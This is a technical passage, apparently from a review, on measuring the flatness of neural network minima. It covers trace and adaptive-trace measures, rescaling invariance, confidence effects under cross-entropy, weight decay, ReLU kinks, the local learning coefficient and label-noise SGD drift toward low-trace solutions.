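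Weight decay restricts the weights further. On the curve ab = 1, the penalty (c/2)(a² + b²) is c at a = b = 1 and about 50c at a = 10, b = 0.1, so the two points no longer have the same total loss. The only minimum with positive weights is at a = b = √(1 − c). Shoham and colleagues use this argument to defend flatness. They say minima of the regularised loss cannot be both good and arbitrarily sharp, as long as the network does not make mistakes with unlimited confidence. They add that the rescaling barely changes the soft rank anyway. With c = 0.01, the soft rank is 0.995 at a = b = 1 and 0.9999 at a = 10, b = 0.1.

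In this example, the penalty is proportional to the trace, so weight decay selects the flattest point on the curve. That is a coincidence of having only two weights. In general, the penalty is lowest when the two layers have equal squared length, while the trace is lowest when T₁ = T₂. With weight normalisation, decay applied to v works against flatness. The length of v has no effect on the predictions, so the penalty shrinks v, and the curvature with respect to v grows as 1/‖v‖².

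Another way out is to ask for the smallest trace among all rescaled copies of a network, which is the same whichever copy we start from. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, find that for D layers it equals

D(T₁T₂…T_D)^(1/D).

On the curve ab = 1, T₁ is b² and T₂ is a², so the formula gives 2 at every point. The same paper also derives an exact method for computing each layer's trace from gradients of the network's outputs. With 1,000 examples, this took 0.021 seconds for a fully connected network, compared with 12.23 seconds for differentiating entry by entry.

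To test the measure, they trained networks on handwritten digits with anywhere from none to all of the labels shuffled. Minimum sharpness rose with the gap between training and test accuracy, and tracked it about as closely as an earlier invariant measure did. This is an easy test, since most measures of complexity rise when a network has to memorise random labels.

For linear networks, Xu and colleagues calculate the smallest trace over all minima. With two layers it is 2S√(kV), where k is the number of outputs, V is the total variance of the inputs and S is the sum of the singular values of the map to be learned, after weighting by the spread of the inputs. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions.) The smallest trace therefore depends only on the function and the data, unlike the trace at the point where training stops.

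### Choosing how to measure a change in the weights

The trace gives the same importance to a change of a given size in every weight. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that flatness depends on the parametrisation only because researchers leave the metric, the rule for measuring distances, implicit. If one states a metric M and transforms it together with the Hessian, tr(M⁻¹H) at a minimum stays the same under any smooth change of variables. In the example θ = 10η, a unit of η counts as ten units of θ, and the factor of 100 disappears. Pouplin and colleagues take the related view that researchers should define flatness relative to each network's own parameter space and not expect it to be invariant.

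These replies deal with changes of variables, but not with the rescaling symmetry. The points a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 lie in the same parameter space, so the ordinary metric still gives traces of 2 and 100.01. Making the trace invariant under rescaling requires a metric that varies from point to point.

Ahmed and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix F, which measures a change in the weights by how much it changes the predicted probabilities. They define sharpness as tr(F⁻¹H) and report that it tracks generalisation on two image datasets in ways the plain trace does not. In theory the measure is invariant, but F has no inverse if moving the weights in some direction changes no prediction, as along the curve ab = 1. In practice they use the sum of H_ii/(F_ii + λ), where λ is a small constant, and acknowledge that this is only approximately invariant.

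For a ReLU network trained with cross-entropy, the residual part of the Hessian has a zero diagonal, so H_ii equals F_ii when both use the same inputs. Each term is then F_ii/(F_ii + λ), which is close to 1 for any weight whose curvature is well above λ. The sum is therefore a soft count of these weights, much like the soft rank, and gives little information about how steep the loss is.

The adaptive trace measures each change relative to the size of the weight it alters:

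Σ_i w_i² H_ii.

In the two-weight example, the adaptive trace is a²b² + b²a² = 2(ab)², which equals 2 everywhere on the curve ab = 1. The same invariance holds for any rescaled layer or unit, because multiplying a weight by α divides its second derivative by α² and multiplies its square by α². The adaptive trace also measures sensitivity to relative noise. If we add noise to each weight with standard deviation s times the weight's size, the loss rises on average by s²/2 times the adaptive trace. In the example, 1% noise raises the loss by an average of 0.0001 at both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1. Some studies that compare flatness with test error use the adaptive trace for that reason.

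A weight of zero contributes nothing to the adaptive trace, however steeply the loss curves along it. The adaptive trace can also change when the network's function does not. For example, a network with two hidden units and no activation function has output f equal to its input x when its input weights and output weights are both (1, 0). For the loss ½(f − 1)² at x = 1, the plain and adaptive traces are both 2. If we rotate both weight vectors to (0.71, 0.71), the function and the plain trace stay the same, but the adaptive trace drops to 1.

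### Relative flatness

A coarser version of the same idea multiplies the trace of one layer's Hessian by the squared length of that layer's weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that rescaling whole layers leaves this product unchanged, though rescaling individual units can change it. They trained a small image classifier, LeNet5, on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of initial weights, four batch sizes and nine random starts for each combination. For the last hidden layer, the product had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalisation gap. They then rescaled the layers of every network by random factors between 5 and 25. The product did not change, but measures based on the Hessian alone now correlated only very weakly with the gap.

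Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, gave the idea a theoretical basis. They split a network into a part that computes m features φ(x) and a layer with weight matrix W that acts on them. Since W(φ + Aφ) = (W + WA)φ for any matrix A, changing the features by Aφ has exactly the same effect as changing the weights by WA. Flatness in the weights is thus robustness in the features. If A is δ times a random rotation, the average rise in loss at a minimum is, to leading order, κδ²/(2m), where

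κ = Σ_s Σ_t (w_s · w_t) tr(H_st).

Here w_s is row s of W, and H_st contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to one weight in row s and one in row t. The quantity κ is called relative flatness, although a large value means a sharp solution.

For a linear model with squared error, κ is a constant times ‖w‖², the usual weight decay penalty. It can therefore differ between weights that have the same trace. In the model with two parameters and two training examples, the trace is 10 at every setting of the weights, while κ is 10‖w‖².

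The link between flatness and test loss requires that the training examples represent the data well in feature space and that small changes to the features don't change the correct label. Petzka and colleagues tested the second condition with artificial data from four clusters, drawing 100 datasets of 500 examples at each degree of separation between the classes. The further apart the classes were, the more strongly relative flatness correlated with the generalisation gap. The correlation disappeared when labels changed within small neighbourhoods.

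They also prove a bound on the gap, but the bound shrinks very slowly, in proportion to n^(−2/(4+m)) for n training examples and m features. With 100 features and 50,000 examples this factor is 0.81, and it reaches 0.5 only at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ examples. The empirical evidence is better. Among 110 LeNet5 networks trained on CIFAR-10, relative flatness correlated more strongly with the gap than the trace, the weight norm and two other measures did.

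### A shift that changes the proxy but no prediction

Computing κ exactly takes some work, so later studies replaced it with an upper bound for the output layer. Let h be the features of an example, W the output weights with one row per class, and p the vector of predicted probabilities. The working proxy is

‖W‖²‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²).

Opazo showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (September 2026) that this proxy can grow without limit while every predicted probability stays the same. Classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities don't change. Exact relative flatness doesn't change either, but ‖W‖² does.

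Suppose there are two classes and one feature, h = 1, and the rows of W are −1 and 1. The probabilities are then 0.12 and 0.88, and the exact measure and the proxy are both 0.42. Adding 10 to both rows leaves the probabilities and the exact measure unchanged, but raises ‖W‖² from 2 to 202 and the proxy to 42.4.

Subtracting the mean row from W before computing the proxy fixes this defect and gives the lowest value among all shifted copies. The defect is mild in ordinary training. In five image classifiers, the uncorrected proxy was initially 10% to 12% above the centred one, and weight decay gradually closed the gap. But some software sets one class's row to zero, and Opazo proves that this makes the proxy twice the centred value, averaged over the choice of class. Centring does not make the proxy accurate. In transformers trained on modular addition, the centred proxy was still 103 to 108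 times the exact value.

The defect matters most to researchers who train on the proxy, as Han and colleagues did in 2025 to test whether networks need flatness to generalise. Opazo built 45 pairs of networks in which both members made the same predictions but one had a proxy 100 times larger. After one training step with the proxy in the objective, the predictions differed in every pair. In the five image classifiers trained from end to end, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. With the centred proxy, the predictions within each pair still matched to within rounding error. Opazo deliberately amplified the shift, so these results show what can happen, not what usually does. The longer training runs did not settle whether exact relative flatness is necessary for generalisation.

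*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026), published a month later, adds that the proxy can change a great deal when only the network's confidence changes. A change in confidence also affects the exact measures, unlike a shift of the rows.

### How confidence flattens the loss

Suppose a network f separates two classes, which we label +1 and −1. Its margin m on an example is its output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the network gives the correct label the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The second derivative of the loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p). In a linear model or a ReLU network, the example therefore contributes

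p(1 − p)‖∇f‖²

to the trace, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.

The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.105 at a margin of 2, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. In a linear model ∇f is the input, so multiplying all the weights by five raises a margin from 2 to 10 and divides the example's contribution by about 2,300. The boundary between the classes does not move, so every predicted label stays the same.

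In a network with several layers, ∇f also grows with the weights, but only as a power of them, while p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially. This table shows the two-weight network with a = b and the logistic loss on the example x = 1, whose margin is ab.

| Margin | Training loss | p(1 − p) | Trace | Adaptive trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.066 | 0.33 |
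| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.00091 | 0.0091 |

The adaptive trace also collapses, though a little more slowly, so a measure that is unaffected by rescaling can still depend on the network's confidence. The probabilities do change here, which can make the test loss worse. The loss on a misclassified example is 2.1 at a margin of −2 and 10 at a margin of −10, where its curvature is as small as that of a correctly classified example with a margin of 10.

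If the network can classify every training example correctly, no finite weights minimise the logistic loss, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. The measured trace then depends on when training stops. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) describes this for linear models, whose Hessian goes to zero as the classifier becomes arbitrarily confident. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) proves that under cross-entropy the Hessian's top eigenvalue tends to zero as the predicted probabilities approach the correct labels, provided the network's derivatives stay locally bounded.

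With squared error, the trace cannot be brought close to zero this way. If the loss averages over K outputs, the curvature along each output's bias is 2/K whatever the other weights are. *Flatland* (2026) reports lower bounds on sharpness of 2/K for squared error and 0 for cross-entropy.

When margins are large, p(1 − p) almost equals the loss, as the last row of the table shows. The trace is then roughly the average of loss times ‖∇f‖² over the training examples. Of two networks trained with cross-entropy, one may have the smaller trace only because it has the smaller training loss. This could also partly explain why Wu and colleagues saw the trace rise and then fall during training. Comparing networks at the same training loss, or dividing the trace by the loss, would remove most of this effect.

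### Weight decay and sharper solutions

In 2020, Granziol predicted from this that networks trained with weight decay should be sharper, even though they usually have higher test accuracy. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which should keep the margins small and the curvature large.

The cleanest test uses logistic regression on handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters and no hidden layer. The loss is convex, so there are no separate basins to compare. Granziol trained the model on 45,000 images for 1,000 epochs at each of three weight decay strengths and measured accuracy on another 5,000 images.

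| Weight decay | Validation accuracy | Top eigenvalue | Mean eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 | 0.0132 |
| 0.0001 | 94% | 14.17 | 0.0153 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 | 0.0171 |

Multiplying the mean eigenvalue by the number of parameters gives traces of about 104, 120 and 134.

Most of the extra curvature comes from the data, even if the measured Hessian includes the weight decay penalty, which adds its coefficient to every eigenvalue. Granziol does not state whether the penalty is included. If it is, it accounts for 0.0001 of the first rise of 0.0021 (5%) and 0.0005 of the total rise of 0.0039 (13%). The differences in accuracy are less certain, since they amount to 26 images for the first step and 4 for the second.

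The deep networks show larger differences in accuracy, but Granziol did not report their traces. Some of the Hessian eigenvalues were negative, so Granziol used the top eigenvalue and the Frobenius norm instead.

| Network | Data | Effect of weight decay on generalisation | Frobenius norm without | Frobenius norm with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Handwritten digits | Accuracy from 94.4% to 96.7% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
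| Nine-layer convolutional | CIFAR-100 | Test loss minus training loss from 1.89 to 1.57 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| PreResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy from 73.12% to 77.36% | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| WideResNet-28×10 | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy up by more than 5 points | 0.00000023 | 0.0001 |

In every case the sharper network generalised better. The top eigenvalue of the WideResNet was almost 30 times larger with weight decay than without. The effect is strongest for the two residual networks, which fitted their training data almost perfectly. This is what one would expect if confidence causes the effect.

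The weight decay penalty cannot explain the last row. Even a weight decay of 0.0001 on 36.5 million parameters adds a term to the Hessian with a Frobenius norm of about 0.6, thousands of times the reported value. Either the measured Hessian leaves the penalty out or Granziol scaled the norm by the number of parameters. In the second case, if the reported norm is a mean squared eigenvalue, a weight decay of 0.0005 contributes only 0.00000025.

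Granziol also trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with ordinary SGD and with Gadam, using weight decay in both cases. Gadam combines Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, with an average of the weights over the later part of training. Both methods reached similar training accuracy, 99.81% for Gadam and 99.64% for SGD, and Gadam generalised better. But the Hessian at Gadam's solution had a top eigenvalue almost 40 times larger, and a Frobenius norm of 0.02 compared with 0.0001 for SGD. In evaluation mode the ratio of the top eigenvalues was similar, about 35. The experiment shows that the flatter solution can generalise worse even when both training methods are well tuned. It does not show that averaging causes the extra curvature, because the methods also used very different weight decay settings.

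Granziol concluded that researchers should abandon the trace and similar measures when they study generalisation. Later work has confirmed the observation but qualified the conclusion. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) reports the same pattern in ResNet-18. Without weight decay, training reached almost zero loss and vanishing sharpness, but the generalisation gap was relatively large. For every kind of regularisation tested, generalisation correlated better with the size of the Jacobian, the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, than with sharpness. On this account, flatness helps only when it goes with a small Jacobian, and cross-entropy breaks that connection because the loss can become flat just because the network becomes more confident. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*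 (2025) similarly finds that flatness guarantees generalisation only together with low confidence.

The effect need not spoil every comparison between networks, however. In the 2021 handwritten-digit experiments, sharpness kept falling after the network's predictions had stopped changing, because the cross-entropy loss kept falling. The extra training changed the sharpness values substantially but hardly changed the correlation between flatness and generalisation across networks. Confidence seems to distort comparisons most when the networks reach different training losses, as they do with and without weight decay.

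The Jacobian is not a universal replacement either. It does not change when we rescale the layers, but Dinh and colleagues had already pointed out that it depends on how the inputs are represented. Dividing every pixel value by 255 and multiplying the first layer's weights by 255 gives the same predictions but a Jacobian 255 times as large.

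## How far from the minimum the trace is informative

However the network is parametrized, the trace is a sum of second derivatives at one point, so it describes the loss only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the solution. But the arguments for flatness concern changes of finite size, such as rounding errors, the noise in a PAC-Bayes bound or the difference between the training loss and the test loss.

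### The term after the trace

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the term after (s²/2) tr(H) in the average rise in loss is (s⁴/8) times a double sum of fourth derivatives. The sum of a function's second derivatives, one per weight, is its Laplacian, written Δ. The trace is the Laplacian of the loss, and the double sum, ΔΔL, is the Laplacian of the trace. It measures how the trace changes, on average, as noise moves the weights away from w. For a smooth loss there is also an exact relation. If δ_v is Gaussian noise with variance v, then

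E[L(w + δ)] − L(w) = ½ ∫₀^{s²} E[tr H(w + δ_v)] dv.

The average rise in loss is s²/2 times the trace averaged over every noise level up to s. The trace at w is a good substitute for this average only if the trace stays roughly constant over the region the noise reaches. The first two terms in the expansion of the rise in s have the same size when s² = 4 tr(H)/|ΔΔL|, and at larger s the trace term no longer dominates.

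### Ripples and flat bottoms

A loss with one weight shows how badly this can go wrong:

L(w) = w²/2 + 0.0001 (1 − cos 1000w).

This is a broad parabola with ripples 0.0002 high and about 0.006 apart. The ripples are almost invisible on a plot, but each differentiation multiplies their amplitude by 1,000, so the curvature at w = 0 is 1 + 0.0001 × 1000² = 101. With noise of s = 0.1, the parabola contributes 0.005 to the average rise and the ripples contribute 0.0001, for a total of 0.0051. The estimate from the trace is 0.505, about 99 times the actual rise.

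The fourth derivative at 0 is −10⁸, so the two terms of the expansion become equal in size at s ≈ 0.002, about a third of the distance between ripples. At s = 0.0002 the trace is accurate to about 1%. Adding the fourth-derivative term does not fix the prediction at s = 0.1, because that term is −1,250. The series converges to 0.0051, but only after thousands of enormous terms cancel.

For the loss w⁴, the trace errs in the opposite direction. The curvature at 0 is zero, so the trace predicts no rise, but the fourth derivative is 24 and the average rise is 3s⁴. At s = 0.1 this is 0.0003, and w⁴ is flatter than the rippled parabola, as their traces indicate. The order reverses at s ≈ 0.41, and at s = 1 the average rise is 3 for w⁴ and 0.5 for the parabola.

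Something like the ripple case occurs in real networks. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) trained three image classifiers (VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet121) with gradient descent until the loss had almost stopped falling, then plotted the loss along the gradient direction. In all three, the loss grew more slowly than a parabola, so the curvature was highest at the bottom and fell with distance. Over a larger range, VGG11 had a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one, both along the gradient and along a random direction. They describe the region where the quadratic approximation holds as very small. They also show that training examples of different magnitudes can produce this structure in a simple two-layer network.

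These are plots along single lines through a few networks, and they do not measure how the trace changes with distance. By contrast, in the fine-tuned networks of Zhang and colleagues, the trace predicted the average rise in loss to within 3%. The two findings are compatible if the noise added to the fine-tuned networks stayed inside the innermost well. They could also differ because the fine-tuned networks started from pretrained weights, while the plotted networks were trained from scratch.

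Subquadratic growth also changes the stability argument for the top eigenvalue. On a parabola, gradient descent diverges if its step size η exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. Ma and colleagues prove that on a symmetric one-dimensional loss whose curvature falls with distance from the minimum, gradient descent above this limit eventually jumps between two points on opposite sides of the minimum. For example, ln cosh w has curvature 1 at the bottom, so the limit is η = 2. With η = 3, the weight alternates between about 1.29 and −1.29. So training can hover around a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. If the learning rate then drops, the weights can fall into a narrow well inside the broad one, and a trace measured at the end of training measures the curvature of the narrow well.

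### Kinks in ReLU networks

The output of a ReLU network has a kink, an abrupt change in slope, where a hidden unit's input crosses zero. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) gives the second derivatives of the output, which contain Dirac delta functions, spikes of zero width. These terms are zero unless a training example lies exactly on a kink, and automatic differentiation omits them. The computed Hessian is therefore correct at almost every point, but it does not include the change in slope when a perturbation moves examples across kinks.

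Automatic differentiation ignores the kink in a ReLU, which can cause a large error in the curvature. For example, suppose a model with one adjustable weight b outputs ReLU(x + b), and its inputs x are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The target output is ½ for every input, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the inputs. This loss has a minimum at b = 0, where the unit is active for half of the inputs. Each active input contributes a curvature of 1, so automatic differentiation gives a second derivative of ½, but the true value is ¼. The missing −¼ is the density of inputs at the kink, ½, multiplied by the error there, 0 − ½.

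With a finite training set, the loss consists of short parabolic pieces of curvature ½, joined at kinks where the slope drops. The computed Hessian gives the right curvature for noise smaller than the distance between kinks, while ¼ is right for noise that crosses many of them. More training data bring the kinks closer together, so the computed Hessian is right over a smaller range.

Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, derives this missing curvature for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs that learn to imitate a fixed network of the same kind. When a single unit imitates another and their output weights have the same sign, the missing curvature is never positive. If their input weight vectors have length one and the angle between them is θ, its trace is −d sin θ/(2π), where d is the number of inputs. With several units the sign can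 vary. For networks of one to four units, the eigenvalues of the missing curvature ranged from −0.95 to 0.07. The missing curvature vanishes when the network imitates its target exactly, because the errors at the kinks are then zero. The trace of a ReLU network is therefore more reliable in this respect at an interpolating solution than at one where the network still makes errors.

Itin also measured the loss along actual training steps of convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, kinks accounted for most of the change in loss that the second-order expansion missed in ReLU networks. Replacing ReLU with Softplus, a smooth version of it, removed this second-order gap and left only a smaller error that grows with the third and fourth powers of the step.

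The omission is worse when the loss contains a derivative of the network, as in physics-informed machine learning, which trains networks to satisfy differential equations. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) shows that automatic differentiation then drops the delta function from the training gradient as well.

### Asymmetric valleys

Third-order terms cancel from the average rise, so a minimum can be much steeper on one side than the other without changing the trace. The losses w²/2 and e^w − w − 1 both have a minimum at 0 with curvature 1. At a distance of 2, the first rises by 2 on both sides, while the second rises by 4.39 on the right and 1.14 on the left.

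He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, found asymmetric directions at every solution they examined in ResNet-110, ResNet-164 and DenseNet-100, with five runs per network on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Along one direction in ResNet-110, at distances between 1.2 and 2.5 from the solution, the slope was below 0.2 on the gentle side and above 1.5 on the steep side. They could not confirm that the solutions were exact minima, so some of the asymmetry might come from a remaining slope at the solutions.

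He et al. argue that the asymmetry matters for test loss. In their model, the test loss is a copy of the training loss shifted by a random amount. With the loss e^w − w − 1 and shifts of 1 to the left or right with equal probability, the expected test loss is 0.54 at the training minimum but only 0.43 at w = −0.43, on the gentle side. For the parabola, which has the same trace, the minimum remains the best point. They found that a horizontal shift of 0.4 along one direction in ResNet-110 reduced the largest gap between the training and test curves from 0.223 to 0.034. They also show that averaging the weights visited by SGD moves the solution towards the gentle side.

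However, the directions that revealed the asymmetry had only positive components, and He and colleagues note that directions with mixed signs are usually not asymmetric. *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the flat region extends further when the signs of the perturbation agree with the signs of the weights. Gaussian noise almost never has this pattern in a large network. Asymmetry is therefore a weak objection to the trace as a measure of average sharpness, but a stronger objection to using the trace to predict test loss, because the shift between training and test loss need not look like Gaussian noise.

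### Minima that the Hessian cannot distinguish

The losses w₁² and w₁² + w₂⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. Any measure computed from the spectrum, including the log-determinant volume, is therefore the same for both. But the first loss is zero along a whole line, whereas the second is zero at a single point. Within the square where both weights are between −1 and 1, the area with loss below a small ε is

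- 4ε^(1/2) for w₁²,
- about 3.5ε^(3/4) for w₁² + w₂⁴.

At ε = 0.0001 the first area is 11 times the second, and at ε = 10⁻⁸ it is 114 times the second.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with such degenerate minima, uses the exponent as a measure of complexity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version for a single minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose expected loss on new data is less than ε above its value at the minimum. As ε shrinks,

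V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). If m = 1, halving an already small ε takes λ additional bits to locate the low-loss region. The LLC is ½ for w₁² and ¾ for w₁² + w₂⁴, so the first minimum is the simpler one.

If all d eigenvalues are positive, the LLC is d/2 whatever their values, and the curvature affects only the constant c. The LLC at minimum B is therefore 50. At A it is ½ if the loss is constant along the ninety-nine directions with zero curvature, and 25.25 if the loss grows as the fourth power of distance along each of them. Lau and colleagues also prove that the LLC is the same after any smooth, invertible change of variables, so rescaling the layers of a ReLU network does not change it.

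To estimate the LLC, they draw weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−t L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where w* is the trained solution, n is the number of training examples and t = n/ln n. The term with γ keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is t times the average rise in training loss over the samples. Along a direction where the loss is ½hx², the samples have variance 1/(th) if γ is negligible, so the average rise is 1/(2t) whatever the curvature h. The direction therefore adds ½ to the estimate. A direction where the loss is x⁴ adds ¼, and an exactly flat one adds nothing.

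Like average sharpness, the LLC estimate is an average rise in loss under noise, but its noise is wide in flat directions and narrow in steep ones. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the estimate equals half the soft rank with c = γ/t, so any other difference between the two comes from higher-order terms in the loss.

Since exact sampling is too slow for large networks, researchers use Langevin dynamics with gradients computed on random batches. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, note that this method is not guaranteed to sample without bias, so they checked its estimates. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the estimates matched those of a full-gradient sampler for training sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. In linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, they matched values known from theory. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU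 network left the estimate unchanged only if the sampler's steps were suitably scaled for each weight. In *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of samplers on linear networks, those with adaptive step sizes performed best.

The true LLC is unknown for large nonlinear networks, so only comparisons between related networks are meaningful. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. Stronger weight decay also lowered the LLC. In contrast, Granziol found that the Hessian's norm and top eigenvalue rose with weight decay while test accuracy improved. The experiments used different networks, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that the two measures can move in opposite directions under the same change in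 training.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared the LLC with how far Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters can be compressed before the loss rises by a fixed amount. Models with larger LLCs were harder to compress. For quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. The paper also extends Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument by proving that a suitable code has an excess length of λ ln n to leading order, while curvature enters only a part that does not grow with n. The experiments do not separate the influence of λ from that of curvature, because rounding perturbs the weights and the LLC is itself estimated from how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed.

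Like the trace, the LLC is a limit, which may be far from the scale of interest. For the loss 10,000w₁², the low-loss area is 0.04ε^(1/2). Its LLC is ½, lower than that of w₁² + w₂⁴, yet its low-loss area is smaller unless ε is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. At practical tolerances, the constant that contains the curvature can outweigh the exponent. The LLC estimator also samples away from the limit. For 50,000 training examples, t is about 4,600, so an LLC estimate of 500 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 0.11 above that of the solution. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) notes that for the loss u²v², whose LLC is ½, the expected estimate at t = 10,000 is below ½. The low-loss volume for u²v² contains the factor −ln ε, so the discrepancy shrinks only logarithmically as t grows.

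*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the limit by estimating the low-loss volume at a stated threshold. This takes far fewer samples than estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC), but it requires choosing the threshold.

### The finite-scale trace

The same step is possible for the trace. The finite-scale trace is the average rise in loss under noise of a chosen size, divided by the square of that size:

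T(s) = E[L(w + δ) − L(w)] / s².

At a minimum of a smooth loss, T(s) approaches ½ tr(H) as s approaches zero. The values of T(s) for three of the one-weight losses above show how much it can change with s.

| Loss | ½ tr(H) | T(0.01) | T(0.1) | T(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w²/2 + 0.0001(1 − cos 1000w) | 50.5 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 3 |
| e^w − w − 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

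Computing T(s) requires only loss values, so it takes kinks into account and works for any activation function. It can also be used to test the ordinary trace, which is informative at the distance of interest if T(s) there is close to ½ tr(H), as in the fine-tuned networks of Zhang and colleagues. Otherwise, the trace describes only a smaller neighbourhood.

If training stops short of a minimum, the gradient g adds an error with standard deviation ‖g‖/s to each draw. This error can be very large when s is small, but pairing w + δ with w − δ removes it.

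The main difficulty is choosing s, though some applications determine it. For example, rounding weights between −1 and 1 to 256 levels causes a typical error of about 0.002, so T(0.002) is the relevant value. In the PAC-Bayes example with a trace of 1,000, the best noise size was 0.028. But someone comparing the flatness of two networks without a particular disturbance in mind has no such guide, and the ranking can depend on s, as it does for w⁴ and the rippled parabola.

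T(s) also depends on the shape of the noise. If every weight receives noise of the same size, rescaling the layers changes T(s) just as it changes the trace. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses noise proportional to each weight's size, so that T(s) approaches half the adaptive trace as s shrinks. On the curve ab = 1 of the two-weight network, this version of T(s) equals 1 + s²/2 at every point, so rescaling does not change it at any noise size.

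Cheng and colleagues found that the perturbation size usually mattered much more for explaining generalisation than the choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue. Their main comparison uses s = 0.5, which changes a typical weight by about half its value and reverses the sign of about one weight in 44. Perturbations this large are far outside the range where a second-order expansion is reliable.

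## Whether training seeks a small trace

The trace could matter even if it describes the loss only very close to a solution. If training lowers the trace, the trace helps to explain which of many solutions a network reaches. Researchers have proved that stochastic gradient descent does lower the trace when fresh random noise is added to the labels at every step. With other kinds of noise or other optimisers, training lowers a different quantity, and the trace can rise.

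### Fast descent and slow drift

In a network with more weights than training examples, the interpolating solutions usually form a minimiser manifold, such as the curve ab = 1 in the two-weight network. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, assume that this manifold is smooth and that the Hessian has the same number of positive eigenvalues everywhere on it. Both conditions hold if a smooth network with one output fits all n examples exactly and the gradients of its output at those examples are linearly independent. The manifold then has dimension d − n, where d is the number of weights, and the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues.

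On such a loss, the gradient first carries the weights to the manifold in roughly 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate. After that the gradient is almost zero, and only noise moves the weights. The random steps mostly cancel, but they leave a systematic drift of order η² per step along the manifold, so the weights need about 1/η² steps to drift a noticeable distance.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, observed both phases in a small ReLU network that fitted a curve through a few points. With noisy labels, the training loss fell almost to zero early on. Much later, the fitted curve became simpler, and its length settled at about 4.3, compared with about 5.2 throughout that period without label noise.

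### Label noise in the two-weight network

Label-noise SGD adds a new random number ε, with mean zero and variance σ², to the label at each step. In the two-weight network, with loss ½(ab − 1)², write r = ab − 1 for the error. One step changes the weights to

a − η(r − ε)b and b − η(r − ε)a.

If we square both and subtract, the terms proportional to η cancel, and the difference a² − b² becomes

(a² − b²)(1 − η²(r − ε)²).

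This holds exactly at every step. Without label noise, r goes to zero and the difference stops changing, so the weights stay where they reached the curve. With label noise, (r − ε)² keeps an average of about σ² when η is small. The difference then shrinks by a fraction of about η²σ² per step until a = b = 1, the point on the curve with the smallest trace.

Suppose η = 0.001, σ = 1, and the weights start near a = 10, b = 0.1, where the trace is 100. Any error in the prediction shrinks by about a tenth at each step, but the trace takes nearly six million steps to come within 1% of its minimum of 2. Label noise lowers the trace fifty-fold while the predictions change only by small fluctuations.

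### Why the drift follows the trace

The same mechanism works in larger networks. With half the squared error as the loss, the noisy gradient of an example at an interpolating solution is −ε∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the output. The covariance of these gradients is σ² times the mean of ∇f∇fᵀ, which equals σ²H. The noise is therefore strong in directions of high curvature and absent in directions of zero curvature.

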